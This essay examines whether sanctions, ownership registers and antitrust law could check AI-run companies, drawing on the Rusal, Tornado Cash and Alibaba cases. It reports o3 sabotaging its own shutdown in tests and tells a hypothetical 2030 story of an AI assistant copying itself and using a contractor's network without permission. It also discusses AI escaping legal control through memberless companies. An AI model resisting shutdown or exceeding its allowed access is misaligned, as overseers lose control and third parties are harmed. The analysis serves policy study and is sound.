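A government can act against a known target much faster through sanctions than through a court case. In April 2018 the US Treasury sanctioned Rusal, one of the world's largest aluminium producers, because of who owned it, and within days cut it off from most of its Western customers. In August 2022 the Treasury tried to do the same to Tornado Cash, a set of programs that hid where cryptocurrency payments came from. Nobody owned the main programs or could switch them off. People used them much less after the sanctions, but they kept running, and a court later ruled that the Treasury had no power to block them.

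### How a listing works

Many American sanctions rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977. The president declares a national emergency over a threat that comes at least largely from abroad, then signs an order describing whose property the government may freeze. The Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), part of the Treasury, decides who fits the description and lists them publicly. American banks must freeze any property they hold that belongs to a listed person, and Americans may not do business with that person. Foreign companies that knowingly handle significant transactions for a listed person risk sanctions themselves, so many of them also stop doing business with that person. Because the law targets foreign threats, it would be of little use against an American AI company that grew too powerful at home.

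Listed people could easily avoid sanctions by trading through a company if the sanctions covered only names on the list. OFAC's *Revised Guidance on Entities Owned by Persons Whose Property and Interests in Property Are Blocked* (2014) therefore extends a listing to any company in which listed persons together own at least 50 per cent, even if the company itself is not listed. Two listed investors with 25 per cent each are enough. The rule also applies down a chain of companies. If a listed person owns half of one company, and that company owns half of another, the rule covers both, although the person is entitled to only a quarter of the second company's profits.

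The rule depends on share ownership, so it doesn't automatically cover a company that a listed person controls in some other way. OFAC warns Americans to be careful with such companies because it may list them later, but listing them can take years. In March 2014 it listed the Russian businessman Arkady Rotenberg, who then sold 79 per cent of a drilling company, Gazprom Burenie, to his son Igor. Arkady's brother Boris, who was also listed, owned another 16 per cent, which was too little to trigger the rule. OFAC listed Igor and the company in April 2018, according to the US Treasury's *Treasury Designates Russian Oligarchs, Officials, and Entities* (2018). Banks also have to find out who owns a company before they can apply the rule, and ownership registers are partly meant to help with this.

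### Seventeen days in the aluminium market

The same announcement listed Oleg Deripaska, a Russian billionaire, and several of his companies. Deripaska owned about 70 per cent of En+ Group, a power and metals company that controlled the aluminium producer Rusal. He held only 0.01 per cent of Rusal directly. To justify the sanctions, the US Treasury cited Russia's occupation of Crimea, its support for the Syrian government and its attempts to subvert Western democracies. It did not accuse Rusal of taking part in any of this, and listed the company only because En+ owned or controlled it.

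Rusal made about 7 per cent of the world's aluminium, and its trade with the West stopped almost at once. Argus Media's *US sanctions cause aluminium market uncertainty* (2018) reported a week after the listing that American banks were refusing to finance Rusal's metal and American traders would not handle it. Shipowners refused to carry its products, and mining companies could not supply its plants, according to Malay Mail (2018). The Treasury had issued temporary licences to soften the disruption, but many companies froze all their dealings with Rusal.

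Aluminium cost $1,967 a tonne before the announcement, according to Mining Journal. On 19 April it reached $2,718, 38 per cent more, after what Mining Weekly's *Sanctions fallout upends metals as aluminum, nickel burst higher* (2018) called a record gain within a single day. In Business Recorder's *Aluminium hits near 7-year peak; nickel rallies to 3-year top* (2018), an analyst at the bank Macquarie estimated that the world outside China would be about 5 million tonnes short if nobody could use Rusal's metal. Exports of partly finished aluminium from China would reduce the gap only to 3.3 million tonnes.

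Much of the harm fell on people who had nothing to do with Russian foreign policy. Rusal's plant at Aughinish in Ireland bought bauxite from Guinea, turned it into alumina, the raw material for aluminium, and sold it to smelters across Europe. Many traders expected Rusal to close plants from Sweden to Jamaica within days.

On 23 April, 17 days after the listing, the Treasury partly backed down. It allowed companies to wind down or maintain existing business with Rusal until 23 October and promised not to punish foreign companies for doing the same, as Crowell & Moring's *RUSAL Receives Extended General License from OFAC* (2018) explains. Steven Mnuchin, the Treasury secretary, cited the "impact on our partners and allies" and said the government was considering a request to lift the sanctions. The price of aluminium fell 8 per cent within minutes and closed at $2,297.

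Chief Justice White had made a similar allowance in 1911, when he let Standard Oil keep trading during its breakup because the country depended on its petroleum. Rusal had a much smaller share of its market, but buyers couldn't replace its metal quickly. A government would find it even harder to cut off an AI company whose systems its own hospitals, banks or armed forces relied on. Barnett, who rates dependence on AI as difficult to reverse, would expect the problem to get worse with time.

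### What Deripaska gave up

The companies stayed on the list while their representatives, led by a former British energy minister, negotiated with OFAC for eight months. A letter to Congress from the US Treasury (2018) sets out the terms. Deripaska had to reduce his stake in En+ from about 70 per cent to 44.95 per cent and could vote no more than 35 per cent of the shares. He would get no cash for the shares he gave up, and his future dividends would go into a frozen account. Eight of En+'s twelve directors had to be independent of him. En+ and Rusal also agreed to send OFAC monthly certificates of compliance and the minutes of their board meetings.

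These terms went well beyond the 50 per cent rule because Deripaska might have kept control with a smaller stake if other shareholders voted with him. OFAC found several shareholders with family or professional ties to him and made En+ assign their votes to an independent third party. It did the same with shares that passed to VTB, a Russian state bank whose chairman it had sanctioned on the same day as Deripaska.

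Lawmakers from both parties opposed the deal. The House voted by a wide margin to reject it, but the measure failed in the Senate, according to Mondaq's *US Indicates Intent to De-List Entities Owned or Controlled by Oleg Deripaska* (2019). OFAC lifted the sanctions on the companies on 27 January 2019 (En+ Group, 2019), less than ten months after imposing them. Deripaska himself remained under sanctions.

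The Treasury told Congress that it had wanted to reduce Deripaska's ownership and end his control. If that was the goal, it largely succeeded, and much faster than any of the antitrust cases against Standard Oil, Microsoft or Google. But when the Treasury first announced the sanctions, it gave the Russian government's conduct abroad as the reason, and the deal required nothing of that government.

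The Treasury also relaxed the pressure before Deripaska had agreed to anything. The Russian economist Andrei Margolin pointed out at the time that the Russian government would have no reason to want a different owner if the plants kept running and workers kept getting paid. Deripaska still gave way, probably because the licence covered only existing contracts and Rusal needed new ones.

### A program that nobody could switch off

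Tornado Cash ran on Ethereum, a blockchain, or public record of transactions kept jointly by thousands of independent computers. Anyone can see which account paid which, so learning who owns an account reveals that person's whole payment history on it. Tornado Cash was a mixer, a service that hides which account money came from. Users paid equal amounts into a shared pool and could later withdraw their money to a different account. If a thousand people had paid in, an observer had roughly a one in a thousand chance of matching a withdrawal to the right deposit.

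When the developers uploaded the first programs in 2019, they could still change the pools. In 2020, more than 1,100 people took part in a procedure that permanently removed this ability. After that, no one could alter or delete at least 20 of the programs, including the pools. The developers then set up an organisation whose members could vote on some optional features, but not on the pools.

OFAC listed Tornado Cash on 8 August 2022. It said that people had laundered more than $7 billion through the service, and it cited Lazarus, a North Korean hacking group whose thefts helped pay for the country's weapons programmes. The service also had lawful users. *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (Willett, 2024), the appeals court's opinion on the sanctions, mentions Tyler Almeida, who used Tornado Cash to donate to the Ukrainian war effort because he feared that Russian hackers might trace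 the gift to him. The opinion also cites an estimate that nearly a quarter of the money sent to mixers in 2022 was tied to laundering, which suggests that many people had other reasons to use them.

### Why the programs were not property

Almeida and five other users sued the Treasury, with open funding from the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. A trial court in Texas ruled against them in August 2023, but the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, reversed that decision on 26 November 2024.

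The 1977 law lets the president freeze "any property in which any foreign country or a national thereof has any interest". The users argued that Tornado Cash was not a foreign person, that the unchangeable programs were not property, and that Tornado Cash had no interest in them. Judge Don Willett, who wrote the opinion, needed only the second argument. The law doesn't define property, so he used dictionaries from around the time it passed and concluded that property must be something a person can own. He reasoned that nobody can own the programs, because owners can normally keep other people from using what they own and nobody can keep anyone from using these. He added that the sanctions had not stopped the North Korean hackers from withdrawing their money.

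The Treasury pointed to its own regulations, which define property to include contracts and services "of any nature". Willett answered that people can own rights in everything on that list. He also said that the programs weren't services, or contracts, even though programmers call them "smart contracts". The Heritage Foundation's *Ending the Treasury Department’s Regulatory Overreach on Crypto Mixer Tornado Cash*, which supports the ruling, quotes him comparing the programs to "a tool that is used in performing a service". The Treasury also compared the programs to patents, since Tornado Cash made money from its mixing service. But the fees came from a separate program that could still be changed and that users didn't have to use.

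The Treasury might have done better a year earlier, when courts still deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. The Supreme Court ended that practice five months before Willett's ruling.

The ruling covers only programs that nobody can change, so the government can still sanction the hackers who use them. But developers can now put a program beyond the reach of this law by giving up control of it. Baker McKenzie's *Price of TORN Token Quintuples After Fifth Circuit Reverses Lower Court* (2024) reports that Willett recognised the problem and left it to Congress, writing that "mending a statute's blind spots" was not a judge's job. The Treasury took Tornado Cash off the list on 21 March 2025.

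### How the sanctions affected use

The sanctions on Tornado Cash had a large effect while they lasted. *Regulating Decentralized Systems* (Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues, 2024), published by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, found that average weekly deposits fell from 1,184 to 307 and withdrawals from 1,093 to 341. TORN, the token that gave its holders votes in the Tornado Cash organisation, lost about 60 per cent of its value within days. Use was still low when the study's data ended in December 2023.

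The pools worked exactly as before, but the main Tornado Cash websites went offline, and some cryptocurrency exchanges blocked payments connected with the listed accounts. The listing may not explain the whole decline, because four days later Dutch authorities announced the arrest of one of the developers, Alexey Pertsev, which alone could have frightened users away.

Tornado Cash also needed the cooperation of builders, the specialist businesses that assemble most Ethereum transactions into blocks before the network records them. Twelve builders produced about 79 per cent of the blocks in the study. At first the sanctions had little visible effect on builders as a group. After the trial court upheld the sanctions in August 2023, some large builders began leaving out Tornado Cash transactions, and two builders then produced over half of the blocks that still included them. Those blocks earned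 lower fees than others, so Brownworth and colleagues think the builders who kept including the transactions acted on principle.

Unlike the number of transactions, the balances in all but the largest pool rose above their earlier average after an initial rush to withdraw. The largest pool held most of the money, so this was only a partial recovery, but it suggests that some users still trusted the service. The study could not identify them. Law-abiding Americans had the most reason to leave and North Korean hackers had the least, so the sanctions may have driven away more lawful users than criminals.

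### Prosecuting the people who wrote the code

Prosecutors could still charge the developers. A Dutch court sentenced Pertsev to 64 months in prison in May 2024, according to DL News. US prosecutors charged Roman Storm and Roman Semenov in August 2023. Two years later, a New York jury convicted Storm of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but could not agree on the more serious charges of conspiring to launder money and to violate sanctions.

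A conviction may deter other developers, but it can't change a program that its creators no longer control. The Treasury could bargain with Deripaska because he had shares and dividends to lose, and because his factories needed banks, ships and raw materials. The Tornado Cash pools had no staff, debts or bank account, and nobody could offer to change them in return for an end to the sanctions.

An AI system without an effective owner would probably be easier to pressure than the Tornado Cash pools. It would need a lot of computing power, and the companies that rent this out have bank accounts and owners who fear sanctions. These companies could cut the system off, but only if they knew which customer it was.

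### The case against punishment without trial

Sanctions are fast partly because the government doesn't have to prove its case in court first. The April 2018 announcement repeated allegations that Deripaska had bribed an official and ordered a murder, but OFAC did not have to prove either. Its formal grounds were that he had acted for a senior Russian official and worked in Russia's energy sector. A listed person can ask OFAC to reconsider or sue, but their property stays frozen in the meantime, and judges must uphold the listing unless it was arbitrary or lacked substantial evidence. Innocent people can also lose access to their money, as when some Tornado Cash users had to apply for a licence to withdraw their own deposits.

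Defenders of sanctions can reply that a public trial would give a target time to move its money, and that a freeze is meant to change behaviour and is easier to reverse than a prison sentence. These are good arguments for a short freeze, but weaker ones for a listing that lasts for years.

A government can also use this power against people merely for displeasing it. In 2025 the United States sanctioned several International Criminal Court judges over rulings concerning American personnel and Israeli leaders. A president could similarly sanction a foreign AI developer to help a favoured American competitor, and companies would have a reason to lobby for such sanctions.

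Courts can correct such mistakes, but slowly. The Tornado Cash users won after more than two years, on the meaning of the word "property". The trial judge had rejected their constitutional claims, which they did not pursue on appeal.

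## Whether companies run by AI could be identified and held to account

The Treasury could bargain with Oleg Deripaska because it knew which companies he owned. Enforcers often know much less about who owns an American company, even when the owners are ordinary people who run it themselves. If AI systems ran the company, enforcers would still need to find its owner, and the company might not have one.

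### The American ownership register

The founder of a new limited liability company (LLC) in Delaware must provide an address and an agent who can accept legal papers, but doesn't have to name the owner. Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act in 2021 to close gaps like this. Leddy's *Domestic entities off the hook for beneficial ownership reporting under final rule* explains that the act at first required a large share of businesses to report their owners, officers and other people in control. The reports went to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a Treasury office that tracks illicit money. Supporters expected them to help investigators uncover shell companies, which exist mainly on paper and can hide whose money is moving.

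FinCEN exempted American companies and American owners from beneficial ownership reporting in March 2025 and made the exemption permanent in August 2026. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's press release, *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026), presents this as relief for millions of law-abiding business owners that does not weaken national security. FinCEN will also delete what Americans have already reported about themselves. According to Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies*, only certain companies formed abroad and registered to do business in the United States still have to report. A company formed in Panama and registered in Texas may therefore have to name its Panamanian owner, but the same owner could form the company in Texas and report nothing.

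The register would not have caught everyone, since a money launderer could lie on the form. Banks also have to identify their customers, so an investigator who knows which bank a company uses may still be able to find its owner. But that takes longer than searching a database, and it doesn't work for an investigator who has only the company's name. *FinCEN Finalizes Changes to the Corporate Transparency Act*, by the law firm Butler Snow, says the rule change is "not necessarily" the end of the act for American companies. Congress hasn't repealed the act, so a later administration could write a different rule, though it would have to collect the deleted records again.

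The European Union still requires its member states to keep registers of beneficial owners. In November 2022 its Court of Justice ended general public access to them, ruling that such access intruded too far on owners' privacy. A 2024 directive gives access to people with a legitimate interest, such as journalists who investigate money laundering.

A register of this kind could help enforcers find a person who uses AI to gain power, or an owner who neglects to supervise an AI system. It would help much less with a company that has no human owner to register.

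### Companies without human members

Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, has argued since 2014 that American law already allows such companies. Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, describes how to create one. A founder forms an LLC as its only member, or owner. The founder then has the LLC adopt an operating agreement, the private contract that sets out how it makes decisions, which binds it to do whatever a particular piece of software decides. Finally, the founder transfers the software and any equipment to the LLC and withdraws, leaving it with no members. The company could still own property, sign contracts and sue. It would also remain subject to ordinary law, and could lose a lawsuit by default if it didn't hire a lawyer.

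The last step is the controversial one. By Bayern's account, his main critic, the lawyer Matthew Scherer, argues that courts would not let an LLC continue without members, even if a literal reading of the statute allowed it. Scherer points to definitions such as New York's, which describes an LLC as an organisation "of one or more persons". Bayern replies that this definition applies only "unless the context otherwise requires", and that the same statute lets a company survive for a time after its last member leaves. Virginia's law even allows an LLC to begin with no members. Bayern's reading of the wording is convincing, but a short gap while a company finds a new member is very different from a company meant to operate without members indefinitely, and a judge might well treat the two differently.

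Bayern also describes ways around the objection. The founder could create two LLCs, make each a member of the other, and then leave both. Each company would then have a member, but not a human one. Or the founder could pay 1,000 strangers a small sum to become members, require 990 of them to approve any change, and pay 20 of them to promise to vote no. At most 980 could then vote for a change, so the human members could never control the company. Courts can dissolve a deadlocked company, but they rarely do.

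Only one state would have to tolerate such arrangements, because the others generally leave a company's internal affairs to the state where it was formed. Operating agreements are also private, so outsiders might never find out. Bayern notes that the simplest method is to give a false name for the member.

*Algorithmic Entities* (LoPucki, 2018) points out that Delaware requires a corporation's directors to be human but lets its charter replace the board with something else. LoPucki tested this by forming BA 230 Corporation, whose charter says that it has no board and that an LLC manages it. The state accepted the papers, which shows that nobody checks for a human director when a corporation is formed, though it doesn't prove that a court would uphold the arrangement.

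Under German law, if shareholders deliberately or through gross negligence let someone who cannot legally be a director run the company, they can be liable to the company for the resulting damage. This gives owners a reason to keep a legally qualified person in charge, but it works only if the company has owners whom a court can reach.

### Why the missing human matters

Bayern sees little danger in companies run by software, because software can already do most of the same things with the help of one willing person or company. LoPucki, a law professor at UCLA, thinks the helper makes a large difference. Most people will refuse to do some things however much they would gain, and they fear prison and the disapproval of friends and relatives. A company with no human controller has nobody to arrest. The person who set it up may also escape serious punishment, because prosecutors might be unable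 to prove that they intended a crime the software chose later.

Software is also easier to copy than a human manager. When LoPucki wrote, Delaware would form a corporation within an hour for $1,000. Each copy of a company would be a separate legal person, so a court that closed one would not affect the others. He imagines ten jurisdictions that each have a 90 per cent chance of banning such companies. If a company had a copy in all ten, one would survive on average. The strategy is less reliable than that average suggests, because if the ten decisions were independent, there would still be about a 35 per cent chance that every copy faced a ban.

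LoPucki expects companies like these to do best in crime, where having no body to arrest helps most. But he argues that software with criminal income would still benefit from a lawful company, because it would need a legal identity to open a bank account, rent property or enforce a contract. A false human identity can be exposed when somebody asks to meet the person, but a company can send a different representative to every meeting without arousing suspicion.

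He concludes that governments should not allow such companies but probably can't stop them, because founders can move them to the most lenient jurisdiction. His article is stronger on the weaknesses of company law than on the software, which in 2018 could not have run much of a business. Since then, the software has improved greatly and American ownership rules have become weaker.

### Thin and thick identity

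In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) propose that the law provide companies for AI systems to run, on condition that an identifiable human owns each company. This is almost the opposite of what LoPucki recommends.

They begin with a story set in 2030, in which someone lets an AI assistant speed up a slow home internet connection. The assistant makes 17 copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out cheap open-source agents. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the home network has been using a defence contractor's connection without permission. The open-source agents no longer exist. The other systems all report that they followed instructions, and nobody admits to controlling the agent that approved the change.

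Thin identity would link an AI agent's act to a responsible human, which is what attribution usually means. Thick identity would identify the agent itself by showing which copies, models and helpers shared a goal, and so should count as one actor, and whether that actor still exists.

Arbel and colleagues think the law will need both, because an owner who takes reasonable care can't foresee everything an agent will do. They compare the agent to a Wal-Mart employee who commits murder. Wal-Mart may deserve blame if a manager ordered the killing or could easily have prevented it, but a legal system that could punish only Wal-Mart would do little to deter the employee.

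A penalty also has to fall on the right agent. Suppose Anna and Betty are twins, and Anna gets the blame for whatever either of them does. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't change what Betty does. If each twin is happy as long as one of them succeeds, Anna will confess to everything, and courts have to punish both to deter either. Copies of an AI system could be like the twins in either case, and an outsider might not know which.

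*IDs for AI Systems*, a 2024 paper by Alan Chan and others, made the more modest proposal of giving an identifier to each running copy of a system, such as a single chat session, so that people dealing with it could look up information about it. Arbel and colleagues think this could supply thin but not thick identity. An identifier on each copy wouldn't show which copies were working towards the same end. The identifiers might still be enough for many purposes. An election regulator looking into a donation, for example, mostly wants to know which person to question.

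Both proposals address a harder problem than the cyberattacks that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026. Those companies were reporting on their own agents and presumably had records of what the agents had done. An outsider who came across an unknown agent would have no such records. The New York Attorney General took about four years to publish her findings on the fake net neutrality comments, even though there were contractors and payments to trace.

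### How an A-corp would work

Arbel and colleagues propose an algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, which humans would own and AI systems would run. Like an ordinary corporation, it could hold property, make contracts and appear in court. Its owners would have to disclose their names, and a sale would take effect only once the new owner was on the public record.

A secret digital key would serve the same purpose as an executive's signature. The owner would give the key to an AI manager, which could then issue narrower permissions to other agents. One agent might be able to inspect network settings without changing them, while another could spend up to $100. Before dealing with an agent, a bank or supplier would check the agent's permission against a national registry, which would take a fraction of a second. The bank or supplier wouldn't need to know whether it had dealt with the same agent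 the day before.

Anything an agent did with a valid permission would count as the A-corp's own act, so the company couldn't escape liability by arguing that the agent had disobeyed. After an accident, investigators could follow the permissions back to the manager's key, and from there to the owner. The supplier wouldn't normally learn the owner's name, just as a shop can accept a credit card without knowing much about the customer.

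Some businesses would probably insist on dealing only with registered agents, but Arbel and colleagues don't think that would be enough. A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car had no chance to check its registration first, and some buyers and sellers prefer not to know whom they are dealing with. Arbel and colleagues would therefore eventually require AI agents that take significant actions in public to register, and businesses to check that they have. They suggest that governments could enforce the rule by controlling access to American markets and computing power. This is also their answer to LoPucki's concern about lenient jurisdictions, since a company that moved abroad would still need customers and computers.

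The requirement to name an owner may be the weakest part of the plan. Arbel and colleagues cite the Corporate Transparency Act as a precedent, but FinCEN has since made that act's exemption for American companies permanent. Congress would have to require more disclosure from A-corps than the government now requires from ordinary companies. Even then, somebody could pay a stand-in to be the registered owner, and the digital records would lead investigators to the wrong person.

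### Would AI agents guard their money?

Thick identity depends on a prediction about behaviour, whereas thin identity mainly requires accurate records. Arbel and colleagues argue that an agent needs resources to achieve almost any goal, above all computing power, without which it can't run. If only an A-corp could legally hold those resources, its AI manager would have a strong reason to give broad permissions only to agents that share its goal. An A-corp whose manager chose badly would waste its money on conflicting projects and eventually fail, so the survivors would tend to behave like single agents with consistent aims. A fine would take away resources that such an A-corp needs, which would give it a reason to obey the law even if it didn't value the law itself.

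This argument requires only that AI systems change course when the consequences of their actions change, not that they are conscious or feel fear. They already do this in ordinary work, for example by trying another method when the first is too slow. But they also respond to details that shouldn't matter. Arbel and colleagues cite tests published by Palisade Research in 2025, in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of 100 early runs. It resisted less when the instructions referred to shutting down "the machine" instead of the model itself. If small changes in wording can have this effect, an agent's goals may not be stable enough for it to protect a company's money for years, as the plan requires. Newer models may be more consistent.

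Fines are also limited, because a company can't lose more than it has. Suppose an A-corp owns $200,000 and could gain another $50,000 from an illegal act, with a one in ten chance of getting caught. Even if a court would take all $250,000, the expected loss would be $25,000, half the gain. Ordinary companies have the same problem, but their managers can go to prison. Arbel and colleagues would generally protect the owners' other property, as the law does for shareholders now. They note that courts can already hold owners personally liable when a company has too little capital or serves to hide a fraud, and they would accept wider liability if experience showed a need for it.

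A more basic problem is that the money belongs to the human owner, who could take it out as dividends and close the company if they disliked the AI manager's goals. Arbel and colleagues concede this in a footnote, but suggest that the owner of a successful A-corp might let the AI spend some of the money on its own goals, as a kind of salary. Without this, a manager whose goals differed from the owner's would have less to lose from a fine and more reason to spend the money quickly.

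Some goals don't require an agent to survive. LoPucki cites a system designed to make as many widgets as possible, whose best plan might be to set up a factory and then destroy itself. Fines would do little to deter such a system once it was close to finishing, or one planning a single act so harmful that no later penalty would matter.

An agent could also avoid the whole system by acting through a willing human, as Bayern described. It would then look like an ordinary customer with an ordinary bank account, though the law could at least punish the human.

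### Who would control the wealth?

A-corps might also speed up the loss of human control by giving AI systems a lawful way to become rich. Arbel and colleagues respond that AI systems with long-term goals will seek resources anyway, and that it is safer if they do so where courts can see and seize the money. They also expect A-corps that profit from trade to help stop one that threatens it. This is plausible while there are many A-corps of similar size, but less so if a few become dominant or if many run on the same model and share its faults.

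Even without A-corps, automation might increase inequality, because much of the income from it might go to the few companies that own the technology. Governments could tax A-corps and give the proceeds to people who had lost their jobs, or to everyone. Voters could also keep AI systems out of critical sectors, or let an A-corp grow only after it had built a good record.

These policies are sensible, but they depend on voters still being able to impose them on companies that had grown very rich. Zingales's account of how market power turns into political power gives reason to doubt that voters could. According to LoPucki, a company run by software would have the right to spend money on political campaigns, because corporations already have that right under *Citizens United*. A legislature might try to withhold it from A-corps when creating them. That would be easier than taking it away later,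 but the courts might not allow it.

### What each check has to find

*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) proposes treating some AI systems as a fourth kind of actor in society, alongside people, states and enterprises. It argues that how a government classifies AI in law affects whether and when AI's power becomes visible to the law. Existing checks have a similar limitation, because each depends on a particular kind of evidence, and even a very powerful actor may escape notice if it doesn't produce that evidence.

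Competition law depends least on finding a human, because a company can have a monopoly whoever runs it. But enforcers measure market share company by company, so many small companies controlled by the same software might look like healthy competition. The lobbying register depends most on finding a human, because its tests count individuals' working time.

| What enforcers or the public must find | A person using AI | A poorly supervised AI system | An AI-run entity that no human controls |
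|---|---|---|---|
| An agreement (price-fixing law) | Messages or contracts between people | Perhaps messages between systems that no owner has read | Perhaps messages, but no human witness |
| A market and a dominant firm (monopolisation law) | Sales under a known company's name | The same | Sales possibly split among many companies with no obvious link |
| A human lobbyist (lobbying register) | Employees, if they spend enough time on it | Perhaps nobody who meets the tests | Nobody, unless it hires one |
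| A donor (campaign-finance reports) | A named person or company, unless a nonprofit hides it | The owner or the owner's company | A company with no person behind it |
| An owner (ownership registers and sanctions) | The person, or a stand-in | The person, who may not know what the system did | Another company, a false name or nobody |
| A visible target (political backlash) | A well-known executive or a building | A product that people use | Little, if it rents its computing and has no public brand |

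## How long the checks took, and whether that is fast enough for AI

Enforcers who know which company to pursue may still act too late. John D. Rockefeller was well known throughout the American oil business, yet Standard Oil dominated refining for more than thirty years before the Supreme Court broke it up. The Chinese government has shown that a state can act against a private company within days, though its methods had serious drawbacks.

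### Ant and Alibaba

Jack Ma co-founded the online retailer Alibaba and controlled Ant Group, which runs the payment app Alipay. In autumn 2020 Ant was about to sell $35 billion of shares in Shanghai and Hong Kong, which would have been the largest share sale in history. On 24 October Ma spoke at a meeting of bankers and regulators in Shanghai. Elegant and Chandler (2020), in *Jack Ma is the poster child of Chinese tech*, report that he criticised the "outdated supervision" of finance.

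Nine days later regulators summoned Ma and Ant's two most senior executives for an interview. The next day, 3 November, the Shanghai exchange suspended the sale, less than 48 hours before trading was due to start. The Hong Kong sale stopped too. The Shanghai Stock Exchange's *Decision to Suspend the Listing of Ant Group Co., Ltd* (2020) cites the interview and "a change in the regulatory environment", and concludes that Ant "may no longer meet" the conditions for listing. *Shanghai stock exchange to suspend $35 billion listing for Ant Group* (Chen and Frost, 2020) reports that regulators had also warned that Ant would face closer scrutiny and restrictions on its capital.

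Government investigators then raided Alibaba on 24 December, and on 10 April 2021 the market regulator fined it 18.23 billion yuan (about $2.78 billion), or 4 per cent of its domestic sales in 2019. According to the state broadcaster CGTN (2021), Alibaba had since 2015 stopped merchants on its platform from opening shops or joining promotions on competing ones. The law firm Slaughter and May notes that three days after the fine, officials called in 34 other large internet companies, gave them a month to correct their practices and told them to promise publicly to obey the law.

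Ma later lost control of Ant as well. In January 2023 the company announced a new voting arrangement that cut his share of the votes from more than half to about 6 per cent.

### What the speed cost

The regulator sent Alibaba its formal objections on 6 April and announced the fine four days later. It could move this quickly because Alibaba had waived its rights to comment, prepare a defence and ask for a hearing, according to *China's antitrust penalty for Alibaba* (Svetlicinii, 2021). Alibaba accepted the penalty the same day (Oxford Law Blogs, 2021). Its acceptance was formally voluntary, but the company had good reason not to argue because its founder had just lost a $35 billion share sale.

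The complaint against Alibaba may well have been sound, since Alibaba's terms resembled the exclusive contracts that an American judge later found illegal in Google's case. But Google could make the government prove its claims in court, where the company defeated the request for a breakup, while no independent judge tested the evidence against Alibaba. Ant's position was worse, because the reason given for suspending its IPO, "a change in the regulatory environment", could cover almost anything. Hackett (2020), in *Why regulators sidelined Ant Financial’s record-setting IPO*, calls the explanation nebulous and reads the suspension as a demonstration of who is in charge in China.

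Investors bore part of the cost of suspending Ant Group's share sale. Alibaba's shares fell heavily the next day, according to The Vibes' *Ant Group's shock IPO suspension hammers Alibaba shares* (2020). People deciding whether to fund another Chinese start-up also had to consider that officials might cancel its share sale two days before trading. The lasting effect on investment is hard to separate from the effects of other changes in the Chinese economy after 2020.

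The speed also depended on whether political leaders wanted to act. The regulator said Alibaba had imposed its terms for five years before the raid, yet the case took less than four months. The timing suggests that Ma's speech prompted the case, though officials may already have been planning tighter rules. Chinese courts don't overrule the Communist Party's leaders, so those leaders can choose whether to punish a company. A company that used AI to gain power while staying useful to them might face no check.

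### The lags compared

The table below shows two delays. The first runs from the conduct or purchase that caused the trouble to the first formal step against it. The second runs from that step to an order, settlement or other result.

| Case | Conduct to first action | First action to remedy | Power left standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Oil | 18 years, from the Cleveland purchases to Ohio's suit | 21 years | The same families owned the successor companies |
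| Google search | No clear start date | Nearly 5 years | Google keeps Chrome, Android and paid default placement |
| Google advertising | About 15 years from buying DoubleClick | Over 3½ years, with the order not yet in force | Google keeps its exchange and ad server |
| Meta | 8 years from buying Instagram | None; the FTC lost after nearly 5 years | All of it |
| Fake net neutrality comments | Months | About 4 years | The repeal stood, and the broadband companies paid no penalty |
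| RealPage | At least 2 years | 15 months | It still recommends rents to competing landlords |
| Data centre ban in Trenton, Ohio | Months | About a year | Developers can build elsewhere |
| Rusal | 4 years from the occupation of Crimea | Under 10 months | Deripaska kept 44.95 per cent of En+ |
| Tornado Cash | 3 years | Days, but the Treasury lifted the sanctions in 2025 | The pools kept running |
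| Alibaba | 5 years | 3½ months | It kept its platform |
| Ant | 9 days from the speech | 1 day | It kept its business, but Ma later lost control |

American monopolisation cases have hardly become faster in a century. The federal case against Standard Oil, the Microsoft case and the Google search case each took between four and five years from suit to remedy. In several cases, even more time passed before anyone sued. The quickest checks either needed no trial, as with sanctions and the Chinese measures, or used a power officials or voters already had over land and share sales.

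These figures depend partly on when the count starts. Google's purchase of DoubleClick, for example, was lawful when it happened. The table also leaves out what companies decided not to do for fear of a lawsuit, so it understates what the checks achieve.

### How much a company can grow during a case

A lag matters more when the target is growing quickly. If a company doubles in size every *d* months and a check takes *L* months to work, the company grows in the meantime by a factor of

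2^(L ÷ d)

A company that grows by 5 per cent a year doubles in size in about 14 years. During a five-year antitrust case it grows by about 28 per cent, so the judge's order applies to much the same company that the government sued.

AI companies have grown far faster. The French technology site Clubic reported in May 2026 that Anthropic had planned for revenue to grow tenfold a year, and that Dario Amodei said it had recently grown faster still. At tenfold a year, revenue doubles about every 3.6 months. During a five-year case, it would double 16.6 times, making it 100,000 times larger.

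This is impossible as a forecast. A source told Reuters in August 2026 that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion. Multiplied by 100,000, that would be $6.5 quadrillion a year, more than fifty times the output of the world economy. Any company would run short of customers, chips or electricity long before then, and its growth would slow.

The formula is more useful over short periods. At the same rate of growth, Anthropic's revenue would nearly double during an investigation as short as Alibaba's, and would grow more than sixfold in the time the Treasury took to settle with Rusal. Halving the lag reduces the growth factor to its square root. If a case took two and a half years instead of five, the fast-growing company would end up 316 times its starting size instead of 100,000 times. For the slow company, the factor would only fall from 1.28 to 1.13.

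However, revenue is only a rough measure of power, because a company can earn a lot even when rivals keep its prices low and its customers can easily leave.

### The argument that AI will outrun the checks

The argument has four premises:

1. People and companies that use AI will gain power faster than earlier ones did.
2. The checks will not speed up enough to match.
3. The power gained in the meantime will weaken the checks.
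4. Nobody will be able to undo the result.

The full argument works only if all four are true. If the fourth is false, for example, the outcome might resemble that of Standard Oil, which held excessive power for decades before a remedy came.

### Faster growth

In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi recorded in December 2025, Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought explained why AI could make growth much faster. Today, once an organisation reaches a certain size, adding staff no longer makes it more effective. With capable AI, its owner could keep buying computing power and running more copies of a system. Some companies could in effect become ten or a hundred times larger while others stayed the same size.

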